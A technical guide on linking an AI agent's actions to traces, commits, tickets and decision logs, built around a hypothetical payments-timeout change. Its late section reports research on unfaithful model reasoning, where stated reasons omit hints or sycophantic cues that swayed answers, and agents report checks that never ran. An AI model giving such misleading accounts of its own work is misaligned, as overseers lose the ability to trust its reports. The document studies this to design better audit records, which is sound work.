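Work often pauses in a queue. Payments-ci might accept the deployment, queue a job and reply at once, and a worker might pick up the job four minutes later. The original web request is over by then, and its `traceparent` header is lost unless payments-ci copied it into the job. With that copy, the worker can open its span as a child of the original call. If the worker handles several jobs together, it should use span links, because a span can have only one parent. A span link is a reference stored on one span that gives the trace ID and span ID of another, and the worker's span can have one for each job in the batch.

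A scheduled job has no caller to inherit identifiers from. If release-helper schedules a check of the payment error rate for 02:00, the scheduler needs to save the trace context, the task ID and the requester with the job. When the job runs, it should start a new trace with a link to the run that scheduled it. A job that repeats every night needs a new trace each time, because reusing the first one would produce a trace that never ends.

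Approvals can take even longer. Release-helper might ask for approval at 17:40 and get it from a colleague at 09:05 the next day. Tracing software usually stores a span only when it ends, so if the harness kept the span open overnight, a restart would lose it. The harness should end the span once it has asked for approval, and save an approval ID with the run ID, the trace context and a hash of the proposed change. The colleague's click starts a new trace that includes the approval ID, and the resumed work links back to both the original trace and the approval trace. If a link fails, an investigator can still search for the approval ID.

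For retries, Kube Agentic Networking recommends using one trace ID for all attempts, because an agent's second attempt often has different arguments or uses a different tool. Each attempt still needs its own span. Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed its older way of resuming after a broken connection. Under the July 2026 specification, a client that loses the connection before the answer arrives has to send the call again with a new ID, so the ID at the top level of an MCP message can't connect the attempts. Payments-ci would treat the two calls as unrelated deployments unless the team's own `tool_call_id` stayed the same.

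Some software drops the headers. For example, syn-zhu (2026) reported that a controller in kagent, an open-source system for running agents, discarded HTTP headers, including `traceparent`, on the way to the agent. The proposed change, *fix: propagate trace context end-to-end for agent Services*, lets the gateway bypass the controller to reach agents and sets up the agents' Python library to read the `traceparent` header. An intermediate service can avoid this fault without tracing software, because the W3C standard lets it forward the header unchanged.

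Sometimes nobody can change a tool to carry trace context. An old deployment system, for example, might have no field for it but let callers fill in a description. The harness can write "run-7c1e" there and store the deployment number that the system returns. Either value is then enough to find the matching record. A planned key like this doesn't depend on chance, unlike the credentials that connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records, which an agent happened to reuse.

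Two companies may not want to share a trace when one calls the other's service. Under the W3C standard, a service may restart the trace at that boundary, but vendors should keep restarts to a minimum so that different tracing products can work together. The companies can exchange a reference number for each call and store it beside their own trace IDs. An investigator then still has to ask the other company for its records, but can use the reference number to identify the call.

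### Identifiers from outside, and personal data

Anyone who can send a request can put any value in `traceparent`. The W3C standard warns that an attacker could reuse trace IDs to make the monitoring data useless, or mark every request for recording to drive up monitoring costs. The first service to receive a call from outside the company should therefore start a new trace, apply its own rule on what to record, and keep the caller's trace ID in a separate field, with a name such as `example.external_trace_id` so that readers know the value is unverified.

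Identifiers for people and agents carry a greater risk. Kube Agentic Networking proposes sending `user.id` and `agent.id` in baggage so services can use them in decisions such as authorization. This is safe only if a gateway replaces any values the caller sent with ones from a login it has checked. Otherwise, a program could put Maria's ID in the header and receive her permissions. MCP's `clientInfo`, which names the calling software, has the same weakness, and Zuplo notes that implementations should not base security decisions on it. Payments-ci should take Maria's and release-helper's identities from the signed token and use trace context only to connect records.

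The W3C standard also forbids putting personal data in `traceparent` and `tracestate`, or generating the random digits from data such as a person's internet address. Baggage needs as much caution, because services may pass it on automatically. If the chat page put Maria's email address in baggage, the address could reach the model provider and every outside tool that release-helper called, and each might log it.

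The simplest precaution is to send only the random run ID. An authorized investigator can use it to look up the requester, the ticket and the owner in the harness's record, but an outsider learns nothing about them from the ID. The build-systems team therefore needs access to that record, or someone to ask, to tell whose deployment it is looking at. The company should remove `baggage` and `tracestate` from calls that leave its network unless somebody has a reason to send them.

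### A test for lost parents

If payments-ci dropped the header, its spans would have a new trace ID, and a search for the original ID would return a shorter trace that looked complete. The test below therefore collects every span from an isolated trial and compares each span's parent with the expected parent.

```python
EXPECTED = {
    ("POST /chat", None),
    ("invoke_agent release-helper", "POST /chat"),
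    ("chat test-model", "invoke_agent release-helper"),
    ("execute_tool deploy", "invoke_agent release-helper"),
    ("tools/call deploy", "execute_tool deploy"),
    ("install payments", "tools/call deploy"),
}

def test_no_span_loses_its_parent(collector):
    collector.clear()
    run_trial_deployment()          # uses a scripted model
    spans = collector.wait_until_quiet(seconds=10)

    by_id = {(s.trace_id, s.span_id): s for s in spans}
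    found = set()
    for s in spans:
        if s.parent_id is None:
            found.add((s.name, None))
        else:
            parent = by_id.get((s.trace_id, s.parent_id))
            found.add((s.name, parent.name if parent else "MISSING"))

    assert found == EXPECTED
```

`collector` and `run_trial_deployment` stand for the team's own test tools. The scripted model returns the same tool call every time, so a failure points to the software rather than a different choice by the model. All services must send their spans to the test collector, with recording switched on for every request.

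The test fails if payments-ci loses the header, because "tools/call deploy" then appears in the result with no parent. It fails with "MISSING" if payments-ci passes the context on but stores no spans of its own, because the collector never received the parent of "install payments". It also fails if a service forwards an outdated parent ID, because its span appears under the wrong operation.

The team should run the test whenever it updates the harness, a gateway or an MCP library. It should also remove `traceparent` once, just before the call reaches payments-ci, to confirm that the test fails. Queued jobs and overnight approvals need a similar test that checks for a link instead of a parent.

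## Linking agent actions to commits and tickets

The trace for OPS-412 runs from Maria's message to the production platform, but it doesn't record why anyone wanted a shorter timeout, and its `edit_file` span may not include the edited text. The ticket gives the reason and the name of the person who asked for the change. The exact change is in the commit, the entry that the version-control system Git creates when someone saves a set of edits. Neither the ticket tracker nor Git requires a run ID, so the team has to add the links itself.

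If the ticket reads "Customers wait 30 seconds at checkout when the payment service doesn't answer", a reviewer can see what the new timeout was for and that nobody had specifically asked for five seconds. If someone in customer support opened the ticket, that person supplied the reason for the change, while Maria set release-helper to work on it, so an investigator may need to talk to both.

### From the ticket to production and back

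Once the tests passed, the harness committed the edit and opened a pull request, a proposal to merge commits into the team's shared branch. After the merge, payments-ci built the code and installed it. Each system creates its own identifier, and an investigator can trace the change from one system to the next only if each also stores an identifier created by an adjacent system.

| Step | Identifier | Link it stores |
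|---|---|---|
| Ticket | OPS-412 | A comment with the run ID and the pull request number |
| Task | OPS-412 | The ticket number, here the same value |
| Run | run-7c1e | The task ID and, later, the commit hash |
| Commit | 3e8f41c | The run ID and ticket number, in its message |
| Pull request | 1873 | The list of its commits |
| Build | build-5521 | The hash of the code it built |
| Deployment | dep-907 | The build number and the run ID |

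Git calculates a commit's hash from its files, its message and the preceding commit, among other things, so a message can't contain its own commit's hash. The harness has to write the run ID into the message before committing, then copy the hash into the run's record.

Someone who starts from the ticket can follow the table down to the time the change reached customers. They would find no review on pull request 1873, which fits the missing approver in the action record but doesn't rule out an approval elsewhere. They should also list every other commit that went out in dep-907, because a colleague's change in the same deployment could have caused the double charges.

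In the other direction, an investigator starts from the suspicious line:

```
git blame -L 18,18 <deployed commit> -- config/payments.yaml
    → 3e8f41c
git log -1 --format='%(trailers:key=Run-ID,valueonly)' 3e8f41c
    → run-7c1e
harness record for run-7c1e
    → request req-90ce, requester usr-2087, task OPS-412
company directory
    → Maria Ochoa
```

`git blame` shows which commit last changed each line of a file. The investigator should run it on the version that was in production at the time of the incident. If the on-call engineer has since restored the 30-second timeout, running it on the current file will show the commit that restored it instead of the earlier change.

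### The commit message

The full message for the change might look like this:

```
Shorten payments retry timeout from 30 s to 5 s

Customers wait up to 30 seconds at checkout when the payment service does not respond. This commit does not change the number of retries.

Agent-ID: agt-31
Agent-Version: 2.8.0
Run-ID: run-7c1e
Task-ID: OPS-412
Ticket: OPS-412
```

The labelled lines at the end are commit trailers, which software can read separately from the rest of the message. They have to form the last paragraph, because Git may miss some or all of them if someone adds a sentence below them or a blank line between them. For work without a ticket, the last trailer would read "Ticket: none".

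The commit message omits Maria's name because Git copies the history to everyone who clones the repository, and removing a name later changes the hash of that commit and every commit after it. Git's author field should name release-helper, but anyone can type any name there, so the repository server's log of which credential pushed the commit is better evidence.

The harness should add the trailers, since it already has the right values. Hernández describes a less reliable method in *lysofdev-ailog*. His tool keeps a log of agents' reasons in the repository, and a Git hook (a script that Git runs at set moments) adds an `Ailog-Entry` trailer to each commit that refers to the most recent log entry. If Maria fixed a spelling mistake by hand just after release-helper had logged its reasons for the timeout, her commit would point to those reasons.

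Opinions differ on how much of the reasoning belongs in the message. *The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review* recommends including the goal, decisions, assumptions and risky areas, because a separate file duplicates information and can become outdated as the code changes. *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by the coding-agent company Cognition, favors a link to the conversation, which may be very long and contain personal information. For release-helper, a sentence or two of explanation and a run ID seem enough, with the fuller reasons in the decision log.

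### What an Agent Trace record contains

A trailer applies to a whole commit. If release-helper had written 40 lines and Maria had rewritten ten of them before the commit, the trailer couldn't show which ten. *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification published in January by the maker of the Cursor code editor, records authorship by line.

Each record lists files, the conversations that contributed to each file, and the ranges of lines that each conversation produced. A contributor's type is human, AI, mixed or unknown. For the timeout, a record could look like this:

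```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "8c2f6b1e-47d0-4a93-b5e8-1d90c7f3a264",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-15T14:05:41Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "3e8f41c07b2d9a56e1f08c43d7a5b96210fe7d84"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "release-helper", "version": "2.8.0" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "config/payments.yaml",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "https://agents.example.com/sessions/ses-b614",
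      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "example/example-model-2026-08-14"
      },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 18, "end_line": 18 }],
      "related": [{
        "type": "ticket",
        "url": "https://tickets.example.com/OPS-412"
      }]
    }]
  }],
  "metadata": { "com.example": { "run_id": "run-7c1e" } }
}
```

To trace a line, a reader runs blame to find the commit, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that includes the line. The ranges use line numbers from the recorded commit, so the reader needs the line's number in that commit, which blame can also show. A range may include a hash of its text, which lets software recognise the code after it has moved.

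The format has no dedicated fields for the requester, ticket, run or approver. The example puts the ticket in `related`, a list of links, and the run ID in `metadata`, which accepts anything. In the forum thread *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a developer suggests linking to a run in much the same way and asks whether tools should use the same few link types. Until they do, another company's software probably won't recognise the team's labels.

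Cursor's specification requires only a version, an ID, a time and a list of files. Its minimal example has neither a commit hash nor a conversation address, so a reader could not find that record through git blame. The team should require both fields. Strict validation would also reject the sample records, because they use the version number "0.1.0" and the schema accepts only two-part numbers such as "1.0".

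Deletions are a more serious gap. The specification counts a deletion as a contribution, but a range must use line numbers from the recorded version, which no longer contains the deleted line. If release-helper had removed a check for duplicate payments, the record would have no line to attribute to it.

The specification does not cover legal ownership, training data or code quality, and it leaves storage to each implementer. *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) proposes a schema that combines file attribution with a record of the session. This would make the explanation less dependent on a vendor's address.

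Cognition lists itself, Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, git-ai, Google Jules, Amp and OpenCode as supporters of Agent Trace, but this doesn't show how many repositories contain the records. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the software consultancy's technology guide, rated the specification "Assess" and reported early interest from teams. In a February note, also titled *Agent Trace* (2026), a developer complains that the specification doesn't explain where or how anyone would use the records, and instead has an agent attach a transcript of each session to its pull requests. The specification is still at version 0.1.0 with the status "RFC" (request for comments), so for now the payments-platform team should treat it as an addition to trailers.

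### Other ways to mark a commit

Some coding agents add a `Co-authored-by` trailer with the product's name and an email address, and hosting services such as GitHub then display the product as a second author. The trailer discloses that an agent took part, but it doesn't identify which run, because every run of the same product would add the same line.

The Linux kernel project asked contributors to disclose AI assistance in an `Assisted-by` trailer with the name of the tool and the model version, but dropped that format within a year. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names advertised proprietary companies and added little useful information. Ryabitsev (2026) replied that an agent could easily add how a contributor had used it, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]".

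Layton, another kernel developer, wanted to remove the tag. He argued that not everyone followed the rule and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. At that point, the only purpose given in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* was tracking "the evolving role of AI in the development process". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected on the mailing list that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas.

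On 8 October, the kernel's Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the tag, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which draws on a report by the news site LWN. Only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle, about 10 percent, carried it. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors used language models. The first percentage is of changes and the second is of contributors, but the tag had clearly missed a lot of AI use. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, others feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked about AI use anyway. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that by then Kroah-Hartman also supported removing the tag.

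Laurent Pinchart, who opposed removal without a replacement, argued that a rule sets expectations even if some people ignore it. The project still supports some disclosure. The Summit suggested that contributors explain how they made a set of patches in the cover letter, the message that introduces the set. Linuxiac adds that the separate guidance on generated content would stay, and a reply to Layton's proposal notes that this guidance calls for contributors to disclose code-generation tools.

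The kernel's low compliance rate is a poor guide to what would happen at the payments company. The kernel depended on thousands of people typing a label that few readers used, while the company's harness writes the trailer automatically and its investigators have a specific use for it. The kernel's documentation still forbids AI agents to add `Signed-off-by`, the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code, and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing the code. The company could adopt a similar rule, since release-helper shouldn't be able to write an approval in a colleague's name.

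If an agent sends patches to outside projects, its owner has to check each project's rules on AI contributions. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted them, though the article gives no count.

A Git note attaches text to an existing commit without changing the commit's hash. *agent-trace CLI*, an independent tool that follows Cursor's specification, stores its records in the user's home directory and can share them through Git notes. Git doesn't fetch notes by default, so a fresh clone won't include them unless someone configures Git to fetch them.

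*agentdiff* connects to several coding agents and writes a signed record for each commit, with the agent, model, line ranges and an excerpt from the prompt. The signature can't show that the tool attributed the lines correctly, and the excerpt may put a customer's name in the repository. Linking to the session instead of including an excerpt avoids the second problem and gives investigators much more detail. Cognition says every coding-agent company has developed this kind of address for its conversations. The link is only useful if the session still exists and the investigator has permission to open it.

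### How links get lost

A squash merge combines the commits in a pull request into one new commit with a new hash. The hosting service may keep only the pull request's title, which drops the trailers, or it may paste the old messages one after another, which leaves most trailers in the middle of the new message, where Git doesn't parse them. If two runs contributed, even a complete list of run IDs can't show which run wrote which line.

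A rebase replays commits on top of a newer version of the branch. The commit messages keep their trailers, but the hashes change, so an Agent Trace record or a Git note may still refer to the old commit. Cursor leaves it to implementers to handle rebases, but accepts change IDs from Jujutsu, a version-control system that keeps those IDs the same after a rebase.

`git blame` shows the last commit that changed each line, so reformatting a line hides the commit that wrote it. This does little harm if the reformatting has its own commit, because blame can skip a list of commits. Copying code into another file also hides its origin. Blame has an option that searches for copied text, but by default it only detects matches with at least 40 letters and digits, so it would miss a single copied line like `retry_timeout_seconds: 5`, which has 20. A content hash doesn't help much with such a short line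 either, because it would match every identical line.

An engineer who finds the ticket rule tiresome might open a single ticket called "agent maintenance" and use it for everything. The links would all work, but nobody could use them to find out why the agent took a particular action.

A check that runs before each merge can catch many of these problems:

| Problem | Check at merge | What it cannot catch |
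|---|---|---|
| Squash merge | Require every run ID from the original commits in the final trailers | Which run wrote which line |
| Rebase | Look up each new hash in the harness's record and update old entries by run ID | Commits that someone rewrites after the merge |
| Reformatting | Rerun the formatter on the previous version and require an identical result; then add the commit to the list that blame skips | Layout changes made by hand |
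| Copied code | Compare new blocks with the hashes of earlier agent-written blocks | Short lines, reworded code and text pasted from a chat |
| Deleted session | Open the link and read the session's expiry date | Deletion after the merge |
| Expired address | Require the session ID beside the address | An address that fails later |
| Reused ticket | Confirm that the ticket is open and names the affected service; flag it after ten pull requests | A plausible but wrong ticket |

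The check should also query the harness to confirm that run-7c1e exists and edited `config/payments.yaml`, because a trailer copied from another commit looks valid. Some hosting services let people edit the commit message after the checks pass, so the team should check the trailers again on the shared branch while the people involved still remember the work. A monthly job that opens a sample of old links can find sessions and addresses that no longer exist.

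### Changes that leave no commit

If release-helper had changed the timeout in a web console, Git would have no record of the change. The same is true when an agent deletes a database row, restarts a server or gives someone access to a system. The team can often record such changes in Git by keeping settings in a file that the deployment system applies, or by writing a database correction as a script that payments-ci runs after a merge. The script's commit shows the command, but not which rows it changed.

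For everything else, the harness should write a change record. Agents sometimes write scripts that generate code, and Cursor suggests copying the files before and after such a script runs and comparing the two. A similar method works for a console, where the harness can read the setting, change it and read it again:

```
change_id       chg-64f0
target          payments console, production, retry timeout
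before          30 s
after           5 s
changed_at      2026-09-15 14:11:47 UTC
agent_id        agt-31
run_id          run-7c1e
task_id         OPS-412
approved_by     none recorded
console_entry   88213
```

The last field is the entry number in the console's own audit log, which gives a reviewer a second source to compare. The old value shows the on-call engineer what to restore.

For a database edit, the harness needs to record the table, the keys of the affected rows and their old values. The old values may include personal data, so they should stay in the database under its usual access rules, and the change record should contain only a reference to them. The harness can save them and make the edit in a single transaction, so that either both happen or neither does. It can also put the run ID, run-7c1e, in a comment inside the database command, so that the ID appears in the database's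 log if the database logs full commands.

People and agents can still make changes without going through the harness. A nightly job can compare the production settings with the last recorded values and report any difference that has no change record. The job won't show who made the change, and it will miss a setting that someone changed and restored between runs.

### Blame and rankings

Once every commit is linked to an agent run and every run to the person who requested it, a manager could count how much of Maria's code came from an agent, or how many of her requests ended in an incident. Cognition lists "management-level dashboards" as a benefit of Agent Trace, but says the records are useful for more than knowing "which AI to blame".

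Such counts would be easy to misread. Maria might have more incidents because she takes riskier tickets. Cursor labels code "mixed" when a person edited AI code or an AI edited human code, so a high share of mixed lines could mean that she corrects the agent carefully or that she lets it rewrite her work.

Ranking people could also damage the record. LinuxStans reports that some kernel contributors left out the `Assisted-by` tag because they feared a backlash, and that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought many were ashamed to admit using the tools. Others hadn't read the rule, so fear and shame don't explain every missing tag. But an engineer who expects the label to count against them has a reason to paste the agent's output into a commit of their own, where the merge check will probably miss it.

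Removing the labels would be unfair in a different way, because an investigator might never learn that the five-second value came from release-helper, and Maria could take the blame for a number she didn't choose.

The team can put the run ID in the commit and keep the requester's identity only in the harness's record, so that nobody can rank engineers from the repository alone. It can limit lookups to people investigating a particular problem, log each lookup, and agree in writing that performance reviews won't use the data. The team doesn't need names to compare how often engineers had to revert changes made by versions 2.7.0 and 2.8.0 of release-helper. A manager with access to both systems could still break the agreement, so someone outside that manager's team should review the log of lookups.

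## Writing decision logs that people can read

The commit message for OPS-412 explains why someone wanted a shorter timeout, but not why the new value was five seconds instead of ten. Neither Maria nor the ticket had specified a number. The model's output may include the reason, but a support manager with angry customers on the phone won't read several hundred lines to find it. A decision log is meant to give that reader a short, time-ordered account of an agent's choices, the model's stated reasons for them, and the rule or approval that applied.

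### One step in three records

The full transcript is all the text that the harness sent to the model and received from it. Just before the edit, the model's output might have included this passage:

```
The ticket describes waits of up to 30 seconds at checkout. That matches
retry_timeout_seconds on line 18 of config/payments.yaml. I could also lower
the number of retries, but the ticket is about waiting. The comment on line 17
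gives 2 seconds as the usual response time, so 5 leaves some room. 10 would
still feel slow at checkout. I'll edit line 18 and then run the payments tests.
```

The action record contains the call that the harness executed:

```
14:03:25  call-a2   repository/edit_file   attempt 1   ok
          file      config/payments.yaml, line 18
          before    retry_timeout_seconds: 30
          after     retry_timeout_seconds: 5
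```

The decision log has an entry for the choice behind that call:

```
14:03:24  Cut the payments retry timeout from 30 s to 5 s for OPS-412.
          Stated grounds: long waits at checkout; a comment in the file gives
          2 s as the usual response time. Rejected: 10 s, still slow; fewer
          retries, not what the ticket is about. Policy 17, rule 4 allows the
          edit; approval not required. Result: file edited.
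```

The transcript has the most detail, but the relevant passage is five lines among the ticket, the whole configuration file and everything else the model received. The action record is the best source for what changed, because ordinary code wrote it. Microsoft lists similar fields for its agent's tool calls, including the tool's name, its input and output, and an ID that pairs the start of a call with its end, but none of them gives a reason for the call. The decision log is quick to read, but the grounds it gives are only the model's account, so each entry needs identifiers that link it to the transcript and the action record.

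### What goes in an entry

| Field | Value for the timeout change | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:24, before the edit | Harness |
| Identifiers | dec-31f8, run-7c1e, agt-31, OPS-412, call-a2 | Harness |
| Choice made | Cut the retry timeout from 30 s to 5 s | Model; the harness compares it with the call's arguments |
| Options rejected | 10 s; fewer retries | Model |
| Stated grounds | Long waits at checkout; usual response time of 2 s | Model |
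| Inputs relied on | OPS-412; config/payments.yaml | Model; the harness checks that the run opened them |
| Rule or approval applied | Policy 17, rule 4; approval not required | The gate that checks tool calls |
| Result | File edited | Harness, after the call |

The decision has its own ID, dec-31f8, because one choice can lead to several calls. Pan (2026), on the TianPan.co blog, also recommends storing the ID of the decision that led to this one. A reader could then trace the deployment at 14:11 back to the choice of five seconds.

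Many logs omit the rejected options. *Brain API* (2026) describes a system that selects a component to serve each request, and compares its decision record with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposal at a time. The decision record contained answers to all six of the paper's audit questions, and the log contained answers to two. The log could not include the alternatives because an admission controller never receives them. Brain API's software ranks the candidates itself, so its record lists alternatives that the program compared, whereas Release-helper's list comes from the model's output, which might include an alternative only because the form has a space for one.

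*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The harness can list everything the run opened, but only the model can list what it relied on, and nobody can fully verify that list. The model's list is still useful because a reviewer of OPS-412 could look up when someone last updated the comment on line 17. They would also notice that none of the cited inputs explains what the payment program does after a timeout.

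The amount of data behind a choice can matter too. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that reviews a person's bedtime reminders. Its log records the period it examined, how much data was available, and a decision and reason for each reminder. Someone who disagreed with a change could see whether it was based on two nights of data or thirty.

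"Policy 17" is too vague for the rule field. The architecture in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) stores the specific clauses behind each decision, so the policy's author can find the clause responsible for a bad outcome. An approval record also needs a reference to what the approver saw. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail* makes this point about hiring, where a recruiter may approve a candidate after reading only the software's summary of an interview. Similarly, a colleague who saw only "shorten the timeout" has not approved the specific change from 30 to 5.

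The harness should write the entry before it runs the call and add the result on a second line afterwards. If release-helper's harness crashed between the two writes, the log would contain a decision without a result, and the on-call engineer would know to check the file. *SenWorld* (2026), a simulation that generates test data, also saves each event before any other part of the program reacts to it.

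### Text that people and programs can both read

Any text editor can display a plain-text log. The payments-platform team could still open the log after leaving its current agent platform, or email it to a lawyer who doesn't know that platform. Standard tools can search the file and compare two copies line by line.

The sentence form shown earlier is pleasant to read, but a program can't reliably extract the approval from it. AWS counts unstructured free text among the common mistakes in logging because teams can't query it efficiently at scale. The same entry as a line of JSON solves this:

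```json
{"time":"2026-09-15T14:03:24Z","decision_id":"dec-31f8","run_id":"run-7c1e","agent_id":"agt-31","task_id":"OPS-412","call_id":"call-a2","choice":"Cut the payments retry timeout from 30 s to 5 s","rejected":["10 s: still slow at checkout","fewer retries: the ticket is about waiting"],"stated_grounds":"Long waits at checkout; a comment in the file gives 2 s as the usual response time","inputs_cited":["OPS-412","config/payments.yaml"],"rule":"policy 17, rule 4: may edit payments configuration","approval":"not required"}
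{"time":"2026-09-15T14:03:25Z","decision_id":"dec-31f8","result":"file edited"}
```

A person can read this with a little patience, and two short commands can answer common questions:

```
grep OPS-412 decisions.jsonl
jq -r 'select(.approval == "none recorded") | .time + "  " + .choice' decisions.jsonl
```

The `grep` command finds the decisions on the ticket. The `jq` command lists every choice that needed an approval but has no approval on record, which would include the deployment at 14:11.

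JSON also protects against forged entries. Suppose someone gave a ticket a title that contained a line break followed by "14:10:30 Deployment approved by usr-0415". In a log of bare sentences, the text after the break could look like a genuine entry. A JSON library writes the line break as the two characters `\n`, so the title stays inside its own field. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* warns that switching its audit log from JSON to a text or CSV format can make the log vulnerable to this again.

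A plain-text format can still be hard to use. Hernández's tool, which links commits to logged reasons, writes one JSON object per line to a file in the repository, and it skips a damaged line with a warning instead of rejecting the file. But it puts the change, the reason and the rejected alternatives in one message field, so nobody can search the alternatives separately. An optional mode adds 1,024 numbers to each entry for searching by meaning. These take up about 8 kilobytes per entry and make it harder to find the sentence a person wants to read.

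The team should store the JSON and have a small program build the sentence from its fields. If a model wrote the sentence separately, it might not match the JSON, and a reader would have to work out which was right.

People may be able to open an old log without understanding its fields. Osmani (2024), in *Automated Decision Logs in AI-Assisted Coding*, thought it optimistic to expect logs from different tools to work together, and there is still no agreed format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a JSON format whose mandatory fields cover the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a trust level, but it is an individual's draft that expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. For now, a page of field definitions beside the log is a reasonable substitute for a shared format.

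GitLab's *Decision log* (2026) instead proposes storing decisions as entries on the ticket itself. An entry can be pending, and assigning it to someone puts it on that person's to-do list, which a text file can't do. The design was still at an early stage in April, and people would need GitLab to read the entries, so a team that uses it should also export them as text.

### Who writes which part

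The model should supply only a description of the choice, the options it rejected, its reasons and the inputs it cites. Ordinary software can fill in the rest of the log entry more reliably.

dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA*, describes a similar division for coding agents. The model's output contains a structured statement of what it intends to do. A conventional program checks that statement, writes it to an append-only log and makes the change to the files. For release-helper, the sequence could be:

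1. The harness requires the four model-written fields with any call that edits a shared file or has an effect outside the repository. It rejects the call if one is missing.
2. The gate applies the team's policy and returns the rule it used, with the approver's ID if there is one.
3. The harness adds the time and identifiers, and writes the entry.
4. The harness runs the call and writes the result.

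The gate has to supply the rule because a model can produce a convincing account of a check that never happened. Pan, in *Your Chain-of-Thought Is a Story, Not an Audit Log*, describes an agent that reports checking a user's permission, looking up the policy and confirming that the request is in scope. Lawyers and auditors may accept that report without knowing whether the check ran. *Think Before You Act* (2026) partly guards against this by logging the rules retrieved for each action. But the agent then decides whether the action complies, so the compliance decision a reviewer reads is still the model's judgment of its own proposal.

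Each approval in a decision log needs a matching record in the system that granted it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives an example in which a mail gateway's log shows that a message was sent, but the authorization server's log has no grant that covers it. An entry in the agent's own log would not prove that the message was approved.

If several agents work at once, they should send their entries to a single process that writes to the file. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend their own abilities, one process appends to an agent's log and everything else sends messages to that process's queue. The same arrangement would put entries from release-helper and test-runner in one agreed order.

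### How often stated reasons leave something out

To test a model's stated reasoning, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and collect the cases where the model's answer changes to match the hint. The hint evidently influenced those answers, so a complete account of the reasoning would mention it.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

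Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those cases, depending on the model. The rate was 53.9 percent for "sycophancy" hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. A passing complaint from Maria that timeouts are always too long might influence a choice in the same way.

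Young also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. That may go too far, because an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out many things. Either way, the result matters for decision logs because a one-sentence reason is probably more like a final answer than a long passage of reasoning.

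These percentages depend partly on how researchers measure them. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The type of hint can matter even more. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025), which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. None of these figures is an error rate for release-helper, because release-helper doesn't answer multiple-choice questions with planted hints.

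Stated reasons can also be unreliable without a planted clue. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* (Pan, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which models sometimes answered yes to both "is X bigger than Y?" and "is Y bigger than X?", and gave a fluent justification each time.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. When they asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain some code, it misstated the range of a function called `randomNum` in 26 of 30 responses. They traced the error to the function's parameter names, because changing `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` reduced it to one of 30 responses. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its standing instructions required a reply with "NO other text". Without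 that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing.

Most of this work used models without visible reasoning. When Karvonen and colleagues tried reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the reasoning text, but they don't give a rate. Three tools that read a model's internal activity gave no improvement over the transcript alone in predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour.

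A model's explanation can omit an influence even if every sentence in it is true. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint adds a slight bias throughout the reasoning, so that its effect builds up mostly without being mentioned. According to the evidence reviewed in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason at length give more faithful explanations than other models, but these are still far from perfect.

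### What a stated reason is evidence of

A stated reason is good evidence of what the model wrote and when, but weak evidence of what caused its choice. The entry for OPS-412 shows that the model cited a usual response time of two seconds, but it might have produced "5" even without that comment, perhaps because five-second timeouts are common in the code it learned from.

Pan argues that the harness should require the model to give its reason before it acts, because a reason given afterwards may be a rationalisation. The order matters because a reason given first is in the context when the model generates the tool call, so it can affect the call. It may still have no effect, and Pan accepts that it won't be perfectly faithful. He recommends labelling it as the model's own report, which is why the field in the example is called `stated_grounds`.

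The reason is still worth storing because people can check its claims. If the comment on line 17 was three years old and the payment service now takes eight seconds, a reviewer can find this serious fault without knowing how the model works internally. An approver can do the same check before the deployment.

### Trace viewers, event journals and later summaries

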